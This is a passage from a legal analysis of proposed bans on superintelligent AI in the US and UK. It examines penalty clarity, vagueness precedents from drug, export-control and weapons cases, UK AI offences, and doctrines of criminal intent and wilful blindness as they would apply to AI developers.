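The legality principle requires the law to define the penalty as well as the crime. In Kafkaris v. Cyprus (2008), a man received a life sentence for three murders. The criminal code prescribed life imprisonment, but prison regulations at the time of the murders defined that as twenty years. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because he could not have worked out, even with legal advice, how long a life sentence would last. Tamietti describes another violation in Camilleri v. Malta (2013), where the maximum sentence depended partly on which court the prosecutor chose. American law gives prosecutors more freedom. In United States v. Batchelder (1979), the Supreme Court let them choose between two gun laws that set different maximum sentences for the same act.

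The Ban Act's 20-year maximum is clear enough if the bill specifies which cases it covers. The penalty for companies is much less clear. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office states that entities "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty", but does not define the term. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes it as the loss of the right to do business.

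Losing a federal charter could be a very different punishment from losing a state one. Most American companies get their charter from a state such as Delaware, but the Ban Act would also require a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. A company that lost only its federal charter could keep running its search engine or cloud business, while one that lost its state charter would cease to exist. The label also does not specify whether the penalty falls on the subsidiary that trained the model or the parent that paid for it, or whether the shareholders could buy the chips from the liquidator and start again.

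If the statute used only the label, a judge would have to decide what the penalty was. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a less obscure penalty in 2002, which let courts order certain offenders to pay any sum up to the value of everything they owned, because the legislature had given judges too little guidance on when to impose it and how much to take. American judges would probably look first for a narrow reading, and the rule of lenity would favour the loss of the federal charter alone. Congress would do better to specify which company the court would dissolve, whether dissolution is mandatory, and what happens to the models, the creditors and the staff.

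Under the UK draft, a company that ignored official precautions before the Home Secretary had set the fine by regulation could not later be fined under that regulation for the breach. The draft's forfeiture provisions would be less open to challenge under Article 7, because the relevant date is when the crime was committed. A court could order the destruction of a dataset collected years before the ban as punishment for a crime committed after it.

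## Prosecutions under comparable technical crimes

Juries without scientific training already decide whether a powder resembles a banned drug or whether a microchip counts as military equipment. Some of these laws describe a property instead of listing every item because people keep inventing new things, a difficulty that a ban on superintelligence shares. Prosecutions under these laws have tested what happens when experts disagree about the property, and when officials settle the question only after the defendant has acted.

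### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

In the early 1980s, underground chemists could evade American drug law by slightly altering the molecule of a controlled drug. The new substance stayed legal until officials added it to the list of controlled drugs. Congress responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act. It treats an unlisted substance meant for human consumption as a controlled drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed one and it has, or the seller claims or intends it to have, a substantially similar effect on the nervous system. An AI ban with a fixed numerical limit would encourage the same kind of evasion, and a drafter might respond by covering systems "substantially similar" to a prohibited one.

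In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed the first prosecution under the Federal Analogue Act for selling AET. The drug company Upjohn had marketed AET as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn it several years later because of toxic side effects. Anyone could still buy it by mail from two chemical manufacturers, and Damon Forbes and his co-defendants allegedly bought it that way and resold it. Prosecutors argued that AET was an analogue of two hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

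The government's own chemists disagreed about whether the three substances were substantially similar. One from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that they were, because they all belong to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist concluded that they were not, based on a different part of the molecule, where AET is a primary amine and the other two are tertiary amines. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists disagreed even about the method for judging similarity. Federal prosecutors had declined to charge Forbes in 1990 because of this dispute, and he had obtained a copy of the DEA report that said so. Two years later the same office charged him over the same sales. The judge found that nothing had changed except the prosecutors and "their hand-picked DEA chemists".

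The judge held the definition void as applied to AET because the defendants had no fair notice and the prosecution looked arbitrary. He read the Act as not requiring a defendant to know that the substance resembled a controlled drug, so guilt would have depended entirely on which experts the jury believed. The following year the DEA added AET to the schedules of controlled substances, so later sellers could no longer make this argument.

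The judge also had to read a missing word back into the statute. An earlier version of the bill had "and" after the requirement of a similar structure, but Congress dropped it without explanation. Read literally, the statute then required only a similar effect, which could make concentrated caffeine or alcohol an illegal drug. The judge's correction helps the drafters of the UK Bill, whose wrong cross-references are the same kind of slip. But his correction narrowed the offence, and a British defendant would object more strongly to one that made her liable.

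Forbes is one trial judge's decision on unusual facts. The defendants were not chemists inventing new drugs, the substance was older than the law, and the government had already declined to prosecute. Most courts have upheld the Act. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar challenge from a man convicted of selling an analogue of the sedative GHB. *United States v. Klecker* (2002), from a federal court in Virginia, collects other rulings on the question. Defendants still argue that the Act is vague. The *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether it is vague as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic form of cannabis.

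In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court weakened one of the grounds for Forbes by holding that the Act does require knowledge. The defendant, Stephen McFadden, had supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. His labels often said that the contents were "not for human consumption" or contained no analogues of certain listed drugs, wording that could only have come from the Act or from somebody who knew it. The trial judge told the jury it need only find that he knowingly sold a substance with certain effects and meant people to consume it.

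The justices held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the mistaken instruction had affected the verdict. They also rejected McFadden's argument that the law would be vague unless they read it even more narrowly, because a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion.

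That answers the objection for a seller who knows he is dealing in something illegal. It is less clear that it answers the objection in Forbes. If DEA chemists cannot agree whether two molecules are substantially similar, it is hard to see how a defendant could *know* that they are. He can know the structure of both molecules perfectly and still be guessing about the legal conclusion. Chief Justice John Roberts saw a related problem. He thought that knowing a drug's identity should not be enough without knowing that the law controls it, and he set the reader a quiz: which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance? (It is hydrocodone.)

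If a ban on AI required knowledge, McFadden would help prosecutors convict a company whose internal messages described its model as superintelligent. It would also help them if the law defined the prohibited model by features the company could measure. If the law used only a phrase like "exceeds human cognitive ability", and government evaluators disagreed about how to test for it, the company would be in much the same position as Forbes.

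### Rifle sights and microchips

American export law uses technical descriptions on a larger scale. The State Department's Munitions List describes military goods that require an export licence, and the Commerce Department keeps a separate list of "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. Only wilful violations can lead to prison, for up to 20 years.

In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that this model qualified, but it had not told the public. At trial an official repeated that conclusion without saying what the specifications were or why the scope met them, and the judge instructed the jury to accept it. Pulungan received a 48-month sentence.

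The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) because prosecutors had not proved that Pulungan knew the scope was on the list and needed a licence. He had lied to business associates about the number of scopes and their destination, and planned to send them through Saudi Arabia, because he believed that the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia. The embargo had ended two years earlier, and the judges held that an intention to break a rule that no longer existed did not prove an intention to break the licensing rule. They also gave little weight to a shopping website's notice that it could not export the scope, since Amazon put a similar notice on orange milk chocolate.

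Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook criticized the government's claim that officials could classify the scope in secret and prevent the jury from questioning the result. He called this a tactic "usually associated with totalitarian régimes". The court did not reverse on this ground, because it was willing to assume that the scope qualified. Easterbrook accepted that nobody could list every military riflescope, since manufacturers keep changing their models. He suggested keeping the general description and adding the name of every scope that officials had tested and found to be covered.

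Zhen Zhou Wu and his former wife Yufeng Wei had a much weaker claim to innocence. Their company, Chitron, spent years buying American electronics for customers in China, including some in the military. When suppliers asked where the parts were going, Wu told an employee to say she did not know. Another employee warned him in 2007 that the company was breaking export law, and Wu replied, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?" The man resigned the next day.

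Two of the charges concerned phase shifters, small chips that can bring radio waves into step. The Munitions List covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for certain military equipment, unless they were in normal commercial use. Officials disagreed about whether these chips qualified. The Commerce Department classified them as dual-use goods in 2002, but a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer in 2003, though not in writing, that they belonged under State Department control. Chitron exported them in June 2006. The State Department ruled on one of the two chips in December 2007 and certified the other to the court shortly before the trial. The trial judge told the jury not to question these determinations.

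In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit rejected the claim that the list was vague but threw out the convictions on those two counts because the jury should have decided whether the chips met the description on the day of the export. The judges wrote that the government may not decide for itself that a defendant's past act broke the law and take that question away from the jury.

The judges did not think the dispute among officials made the law vague. Two police officers may measure a shotgun barrel differently, but the legal minimum of 18 inches is still clear. They also noted that Wu had advertised himself as an expert on export rules, that suppliers had warned Chitron in writing about the chips, and that exporters could ask the State Department for a ruling in advance.

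This reasoning can be reconciled with Forbes, even though government experts disagreed in both cases, because they disagreed about different things. The export rule identified the facts that mattered, namely who the chips were designed for and whether civilians normally used them. Chemists in Forbes had no agreed way to decide what would count as similarity. A ban on superintelligence would therefore be safer from a vagueness challenge if it named the tests, even if experts then argued about the results, than if it left evaluators to argue about which tests to use, as the drug law did with similarity.

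Other charges against Wu show how a numerical property simplifies a case. Chitron had also exported electronic converters, and the Commerce Department's list covered any that could work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The trial judge made the same mistake in instructing the jury on these charges, but the First Circuit upheld the convictions because the manufacturer's own specifications put the parts within the rule, and any properly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict.

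*United States v. Shih* (2023) is closer to AI because it concerned whether a product can have a prohibited capability before anyone has tested it. An American foundry had made prototype chips to a Chinese company's design, and the export rule applied to chips "rated for operation" above certain frequencies and power levels. The trial judge acquitted Yi-Chi Shih on one count because nobody had tested the chips before they left the country. The Ninth Circuit restored the jury's verdict, holding that "rated" means roughly the same as "designed". Otherwise, an exporter could run a reliable simulation, ship the chips, and test them only once they were abroad.

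AI companies would have the same incentive to avoid testing if a ban applied only to models with proven abilities. Judging by Shih, a court would resist reading the ban that way if the statute's wording allowed another reading. But the designers in Shih had simulated the chips' performance before manufacture, and later tests in China agreed with the simulations. The comparison to AI would be weak unless forecasts of a new model's abilities were similarly reliable.

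### A declaration after the model exists

Suppose a company finishes a model in March, and the Department of Artificial Intelligence that the Ban Act would create declares it superintelligent in September. Under Wu, prosecutors would have to prove to the jury that the model already met the statutory definition in March, and the declaration alone would not be enough. The department's examiners could testify, but the company could call its own experts, and the jury would be free to disbelieve the examiners.

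The government can partly answer this with *United States v. Mak* (2012). Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor, gave his brother encrypted files about technology for making submarines quieter, and the authorities arrested the brother at Los Angeles International Airport before he could board a flight to Hong Kong. The State Department did not certify the documents as military data until eight to eleven months after the arrests. The Ninth Circuit found no retroactive punishment because the Munitions List already covered data about warships, and the certificate only confirmed this. Mak had not raised the point at his trial, so the court was looking only for an obvious error. Even so, the decision suggests that a late declaration does little harm if the model plainly qualified all along. A declaration is most dangerous to a defendant whose model is near the boundary, and Wu protects her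 in that case.

The government has a stronger case over what the company does after the declaration. The First Circuit distinguished two earlier cases in which juries had to accept an official designation, because officials had made those designations before the defendants acted. Congress could therefore make the September declaration binding in a prosecution for running the model in October. The declaration would have to be public to be useful against anyone other than the developer. If officials told only the company, a hospital using a copy of the model would know no more about the model's legal status than Pulungan knew about the status of his riflescopes.

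The word "wilfully" protected Pulungan, but the Ban Act reportedly punishes recklessness as well. A hospital that kept using the model after reading alarming news reports about it might not have the same protection. The UK draft deals with part of the problem through stop orders, which specify what a named developer must stop doing. But it also lets officials withhold detailed test results from the company, and an English jury might share Easterbrook's dislike of evidence that the government keeps secret until the trial.

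A system of declarations works for possession and deployment because both continue after the model exists, but it cannot give advance notice to the people who build the first model.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Sanders and Casar compare the Ban Act's 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but their summary does not name a statute. The main law on the subject, the Atomic Energy Act, is harsher. It forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon without authority, and since 2004 the sentence has been at least 25 years and up to life. The comparison better fits another federal crime with a 20-year maximum, wilfully taking part in the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist organisation or a state sponsor of terrorism. The export laws in Pulungan and Wu have the same maximum and could apply to someone who sent bomb components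 abroad.

The nuclear offence is also much easier to define. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. Nobody builds such a device while trying to make something else. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable physical mechanism to identify it, and its developers may sincerely intend it for office work.

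Nuclear *information* has been harder to control. The Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Officials and critics call such data "born secret", because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of the idea, even if they have never seen a government document. Disclosing the data is a crime if the person has reason to believe that this will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country.

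In 1979 the government used this law to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government learned of the article when the magazine sent it a draft to check for accuracy. Physicists disagreed about the danger. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government, while scientists from a national laboratory supported the magazine.

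Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He held that the law was not vague as applied to the article and that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. Prosecutors never charged anyone, and no appeals court ruled on the injunction.

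The case is weak authority for a ban on AI because it was a civil action that ended without a final decision. Still, it suggests that a judge who fears a catastrophe will be reluctant to find a law vague. It also shows that a restriction on knowledge can apply to someone who works only from public material. If a ban covered research that "facilitates" superintelligence, as clause 7 of the UK draft does, a researcher who combined published training methods into a better one would be in Morland's position.

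Congress wrote the chemical weapons law even more broadly. The 1998 statute makes it a crime to knowingly develop, possess or use a chemical weapon, which it defines as any toxic chemical or precursor that a person does not intend for a peaceful or other permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, which includes several found in many kitchens.

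Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, under this law for attacking her husband's lover. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online, and went to the lover's home at least 24 times to spread them on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The victim's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond received a six-year sentence.

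All nine justices agreed in 2014 that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. The majority read the statute narrowly, partly because states normally prosecute ordinary assaults and Congress had not clearly said it meant to take over that work, and partly because of what people usually mean by "chemical weapon". Justice Antonin Scalia thought the text plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no constitutional power to make her conduct a federal crime. He complained that the majority had turned a "merely broad" law into one that was "broad and unintelligible".

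Scalia's complaint deserves some weight in drafting a ban on superintelligence. Before the ruling, a chemist could tell from the text that almost any hostile use of a toxic chemical was a crime. Afterwards, she had to guess whether a court would find her case enough like warfare. If Congress wrote the Ban Act's precursor provision very broadly and relied on judges to exclude the harmless cases, companies would have to guess in the same way until the judges had done so. Judges would also find it harder to rely on ordinary meaning, as the majority did, because "superintelligence" no longer has an ordinary meaning.

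The chemical weapons law's exemption for permitted purposes is nonetheless worth copying. The definition of a chemical weapon excludes chemicals intended for those purposes, so a manufacturer can lawfully handle very dangerous substances as long as it means to make dyes or pesticides. A similar exemption would be harder to justify in an AI law, since the bans' supporters fear that a superintelligent system would be dangerous whatever its makers intended.

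### British offences aimed at AI

The United Kingdom has already criminalised building one kind of AI tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating sexual abuse images of children, or to possess or supply such a thing. The thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years, and a director or manager who consents to or connives at a company's offence is also guilty.

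The law defines the tool by what somebody made or adapted it for, regardless of how capable it is, and its description of the illegal images comes from statutes of 1978 and 2009 that British courts already know. An ordinary image model that a criminal could misuse would therefore probably fall outside the offence until someone adapted it to make such images. This approach suits a tool with a single bad purpose, but it would not work for superintelligence, which may be dangerous even if nobody made it for a dangerous purpose.

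A person charged with possessing or supplying an image generator has a defence if she proves that she did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. The defence does not cover making one, presumably because the drafters thought nobody would do so unknowingly. That assumption is fair for image generators, but it fits superintelligence poorly because a developer may build it without expecting to.

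The law is more lenient towards companies that host other people's files, which commit no offence if they did not know about a generator and promptly remove it on finding out. Similar wording in the UK Bill's offence of operating a superintelligent system would give a developer time for an orderly shutdown.

Safety testing can also be a crime, because a tester may have to produce illegal images to find out whether a model can. The UK government warned Parliament in a memorandum that without testing, developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail. The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests to investigate image generators. In November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, announced a wider power in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. It covers tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without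 consent. Ministers can use regulations to give authorised testers a defence. The same approach could protect an evaluator who has to run a suspected superintelligence to find out whether it is one.

No court has yet ruled on any of this. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the law firm DWF reports in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still showed the image-generator offences as not in force in any part of the United Kingdom.

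On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords also added amendments by Baroness Kidron to the same bill. They would have made it a crime to develop or supply chatbots that produce certain content. RPC, another law firm, summarises the amendments in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For adult users the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For children it also covered pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-injury, eating disorders, serious violence and bullying. Suppliers would have had to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot to the public, and offenders would have faced up to five years in prison. Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter, told the Lords that the amendments would make senior technology executives personally liable, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

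The amendments did not become law. The government preferred to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, and offered a progress report by the end of the year. Hansard records that Kidron told the Lords on 16 April that this was "process not action" and asked them to insist on her version. They refused by 121 votes to 115, according to the division record in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). RPC's article, published in June, still describes the amendments as pending.

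If the proposals had passed, courts would have had to decide what it means for a chatbot to "produce" something. A chatbot may give a harmful answer only once in a million conversations, after a user has spent an hour trying to provoke it. The duty to assess risks was much clearer, because a company knows whether it has carried out an assessment. A superintelligence ban could include a similar duty alongside its main offence, although a careless company might satisfy it with paperwork.

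### What a finished object can settle

The nine examples define their subjects in quite different ways, and the differences go a long way towards explaining the results.

| Case or law | What made the thing illegal | State of mind | Result | Use for a superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes (1992) | Structure "substantially similar" to a listed drug | None as to similarity, as the judge read the law | Void as applied | Agree on the method of measurement first |
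| McFadden (2015) | The same | Knowledge of the drug's status or defining features | Sent back over the jury instruction | Knowledge cures some vagueness |
| Pulungan (2009) | "Manufactured to military specifications" | Wilfulness | Conviction reversed | Publish official classifications |
| Wu (2013) | Designed for military equipment and not in normal commercial use | Wilfulness | Two counts vacated, 15 upheld | A later declaration cannot bind the jury |
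| Shih (2023) | "Rated for operation" above set frequencies and power | Wilfulness | Conviction restored | Avoiding tests need not avoid liability |
| *The Progressive* (1979) | "All data concerning" atomic weapons | Reason to believe in harm to the US or advantage to a foreign country | Injunction, then case dropped | Bans on knowledge reach public research |
| Bond (2014) | Any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose | Knowledge | Conviction overturned | Very broad wording leaves the boundary to judges |
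| UK image generators (2026) | Made or adapted to create illegal images | Defendant must disprove knowledge and suspicion, except for making | Not in force in August 2026 | Authorise testers; give hosts time to act |
| UK chatbot amendments (2026) | Producing specified harmful content, or supply without a risk assessment | Untested in court | Rejected | Some duties are knowable in advance |

The defendants who lost were seldom open about what they were doing. Wu's company hid its Chinese customers from suppliers, and Shih told the foundry that his chips would stay in the United States. Such deception made it much easier for juries to infer that the defendants knew the law. A laboratory that announces its training run, publishes its safety plans and believes its lawyers' advice would give prosecutors far less evidence of that kind.

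A more basic difference is that a court in a drug or weapons case usually has something to examine. Chemists can analyse the powder, and engineers can measure the chip. Even where the law forbids developing a weapon, the designer's drawings show fairly well what the finished device will do, so police can intervene early and prosecutors can still prove what the project was for. A plan for a training run does not show what the resulting model will do, and a ban on development has to take effect before there is a model to examine.

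## Court decisions on criminal intent

Before a model exists, prosecutors have little to examine except what its developers wanted, expected and knew. Rules on criminal intent determine how much of that prosecutors must prove. These rules also affect whether a ban gives fair notice, because courts tolerate looser wording in a law that punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

### Intent as a source of notice

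In Screws v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court upheld a civil rights law on the ground that a person who sets out to do exactly what a law forbids cannot complain of a lack of fair warning. A Georgia sheriff, Claude Screws, and two other officers had beaten a handcuffed Black man, Robert Hall, to death. Federal prosecutors charged them with "willfully" depriving Hall of his constitutional rights. Courts keep recognising new constitutional rights, so no official could look up a complete list. The Court therefore read "willfully" to require an intent to take away a right that the Constitution or earlier decisions had already made definite. Three dissenting justices objected that doing something wilfully does not make an undefined offence definite.

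In *Nova Records, Inc. v. Sendak*, Judge Pell (1983) explains when that objection succeeds. Indiana had made it a felony to manufacture or sell an object that the person "intends to be used primarily for" taking illegal drugs, testing them or strengthening their effect. The law listed no examples. Several shops removed water pipes from their shelves and sued, arguing that the law was too vague.

Judge Pell wrote for the Seventh Circuit that an intent requirement cannot cure vagueness if intending to do something ambiguous is enough to satisfy it. A law against intentionally selling "drug paraphernalia" is circular in this way, because a shopkeeper who does not know what counts as paraphernalia learns nothing from the word "intentionally". The court upheld Indiana's law because it depended on what the shopkeeper meant a pipe to be used for, and people know what it is to smoke marijuana.

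In a ban on "intentionally developing a system that exceeds human cognitive ability in most domains", the word "intentionally" does not clarify which systems are covered. A ban on building a system intending it to design its successor without human direction would be much closer to Indiana's law, because an engineer knows whether she intends that.

Pipes are an imperfect comparison for superintelligence, however. As Pell notes, most of the objects in these cases have several uses, so the owner's intent is the only practical way to decide when one becomes paraphernalia. But a system able to overpower a government would be just as dangerous if its makers had wanted an office assistant. A ban that defines the prohibited system by its makers' intent will therefore not cover a company that builds one by accident.

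An intent requirement also does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement than to give notice. Before one of the first arrests under the Indiana law, an officer bought a ceramic cigarette holder and a pipe with two bowls, and used them to get a search warrant. The police then seized many kinds of pipes, along with mirrors and spoons. They could not see what the shopkeeper intended, so they went by what the goods looked like. Pell left the problem of arbitrary enforcement for a later case. Investigators looking at an AI company from outside would see its chips, electricity use and press releases, and would have to guess what it intended.

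### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

"Knowingly" usually means that the defendant knew the facts that made the act a crime, not that she knew it was a crime. Harold Staples owned a rifle altered to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. He said it had never fired automatically while he had it. In Staples v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically, but not that he knew he should have registered it.

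The statute in Staples did not mention a mental state. The Court read one into it because the offence carried up to ten years in prison and because millions of Americans lawfully own rifles, so owning one gives a person no reason to check the law. In a 1971 case about hand grenades, the Court had required less proof of the defendant's mental state, because grenade owners can hardly be surprised to learn that the law regulates them. If a ban on superintelligence did not mention a mental state, a court would have to decide whether a large AI model is more like a rifle or a grenade. Ordinary businesses use models every day, which supports the comparison to rifles and therefore a mental state requirement.

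In Posters 'N' Things v. United States (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a shop selling pipes had to know that customers were likely to use them with illegal drugs, but not that the pipes were "drug paraphernalia" within the meaning of the statute. The Court took a similar approach to drugs that resemble banned ones in McFadden v. United States (2015). An engineer who knows that her model outperforms human experts at nearly everything could therefore be guilty under a "knowingly" standard even if she sincerely believes that the legal term "superintelligence" does not cover it.

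Ruan v. United States (2022) comes closer to requiring knowledge of the law. Two doctors were serving sentences of more than 20 years for prescribing opioids outside the limits of their authority. A federal regulation allowed prescriptions for a "legitimate medical purpose", which the Court considered imprecise wording. It held that once a doctor shows that he had authority to prescribe, the government must prove that he knew he was exceeding it or intended to. A doctor who sincerely but unreasonably believed he was acting within his authority is therefore not guilty, although a jury may doubt that the belief was sincere.

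This could matter a great deal under the Ban Act, which would let companies with a federal charter build advanced AI. A company that misread its charter and trained a model the charter did not allow would be in much the same position as the doctors in Ruan. But Ruan interpreted the words "knowingly or intentionally" in one drug statute, and the Ban Act's penalties also cover recklessness, according to Reason. A company that suspected its charter did not cover a training run might still be guilty if it went ahead.

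Congress can go further and require proof that the defendant knew the act was illegal. It usually does this with the word "willfully" in complicated fields such as tax. In Cheek v. United States (1991), an airline pilot had stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of people who believed that wages were not income. The Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law, however unreasonable, was a defence. His belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defence, because it showed that he knew what they required. A laboratory that ignored a ban because its lawyers thought it void for vagueness would likewise risk conviction if the courts disagreed.

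United States v. U.S. Gypsum (1978) explains why courts require intent where lawful and unlawful conduct are hard to tell apart. Plasterboard makers had telephoned competitors to check the prices they were offering. Such calls can be part of a price-fixing conspiracy, but the companies said they were trying to comply with another law, which allowed a discount if it matched a competitor's offer. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had affected prices, the companies were legally presumed to have intended that effect.

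In Gypsum, a Sherman Act case, the Supreme Court held that the jury had to find intent for itself. Without that requirement, businesses might avoid useful conduct merely because it was close to illegal. Sixty-five years earlier, in Nash, the Court had accepted that a businessman could go to prison under the same statute for misjudging a matter of degree. Gypsum did not overrule Nash, but it reduced that risk by requiring proof of intent. Prosecutors can still meet this requirement, because where the harmful effect occurred, it is enough that the defendant knew it would probably follow.

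AI research has the same difficulty as the telephone calls. Work that makes a model better at finding its own mistakes makes it more reliable for a hospital and better at long, unsupervised tasks. The same experiment may serve either aim, and then only the researchers' purpose separates a lawful project from a crime.

### How a developer might avoid knowing

If guilt depends on knowledge, a company has a reason to avoid that knowledge, most simply by skipping the tests that would provide it. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as if she knew it.

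The leading decision is Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patent, but did not tell him that the fryer was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness has two requirements: the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. It found enough evidence that Pentalpha met both. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, which the justices rejected as too close to recklessness. Justice Kennedy dissented alone because he did not accept that wilful blindness is a kind of knowledge. Although the case was civil, the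 Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* suggests that the test may apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

A laboratory meets both requirements for willful blindness if it strongly suspects that its finished model is illegal and cancels a scheduled evaluation to avoid finding out. A laboratory that asks its lawyers for an opinion but leaves out the alarming test results probably meets them too. A laboratory that never planned an evaluation is harder to convict, because it may not have taken any deliberate step to avoid learning the truth.

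Wilful blindness fits offences of possession and deployment, where there is a model to test, much better than an offence of development, because the model does not yet exist when someone starts a training run. Courts developed the doctrine in cases about facts that already existed, such as the contents of a suitcase or the existence of a patent. The Model Penal Code likewise treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge only for an existing fact, and requires practical certainty for a future result.

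A second method is to adopt a convenient reading of an unclear term. *Supreme Court maintains focus on defendant’s subjective beliefs* (Elberg, 2023) describes how the Supreme Court dealt with this in a civil fraud case. The pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway had to charge government health programmes no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. They sold drugs to many customers at a discount but allegedly kept reporting the higher price. An appeals court ruled that they could not have acted knowingly, because the phrase had a reasonable reading under which the higher price was correct. It didn't matter to that court whether anyone at the companies had believed this reading at the time.

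The justices unanimously disagreed. Under the False Claims Act, the fraud statute in the case, knowledge depends on what the defendant actually thought when it made the claim. An AI company's lawyer might argue at trial that "exceeds human cognitive ability" means exceeding the combined work of all living experts. Under the same test, that argument would not disprove knowledge if the company's messages showed that its executives had understood the phrase to mean exceeding an ordinary expert's ability and knew their model did so.

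Elberg points out that the Court did not resolve a harder case, which Justice Kavanaugh had raised. In it, a company sees three possible readings of the law, one safe, one a little aggressive and one very aggressive, and honestly thinks the very aggressive one is reasonable. The Court did not decide whether the company acted knowingly if a court later rejects that reading. Well-advised AI companies would often be in this position. They would know that their reading was disputed, which is at least some evidence of recklessness.

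SuperValu would not apply to every criminal ban. If a ban requires only that the defendant knew the facts, as in Staples, an honest misreading of the law is no defence. And if the lenient reading turns out to be correct, the company has done nothing illegal, whatever its executives believed. Pulungan thought he was breaking an embargo, but it had already ended, and his mistaken belief did not make him guilty.

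The third method is to spread the knowledge among staff. The evaluation team knows the test scores, the engineers know how much computation the next run will use, the executives know what the company wants the model to do, and perhaps nobody knows all three. American law makes this hard for a company to exploit. A company is generally responsible for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), the First Circuit went further and allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew the reporting rule.

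Not all judges accept adding together what different employees knew to establish what a company knew. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let knowledge be proved this way under the False Claims Act, because a company could then be guilty of fraud when no individual had done anything dishonest. English law has been more cautious still. Prosecutors traditionally had to show that somebody senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" had the guilty state of mind, which made large companies harder to convict than small ones. A 2023 statute replaced this rule for economic crimes with one that covers senior managers, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the new rule to crimes generally, though prosecutors must still show that one senior manager had the necessary state of mind.

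In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court based an executive's criminal liability on his job rather than his knowledge. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found evidence of rats again on their next visit. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. He could have avoided conviction only by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

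Park's total fine was $250, and the maximum sentence for a first offence was a year in prison. His case therefore gives limited support for imprisoning a chief executive for decades over a model that a subordinate trained. It supports narrower duties much better, such as making sure evaluations take place and somebody reads the results.

### The fault rules in the UK draft

The definition of superintelligence in the bill Sobel introduced, as quoted in Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026), differs from clause 3 of the May draft by one word. The draft is therefore probably a good guide to the rest of the bill, including its fault rules.

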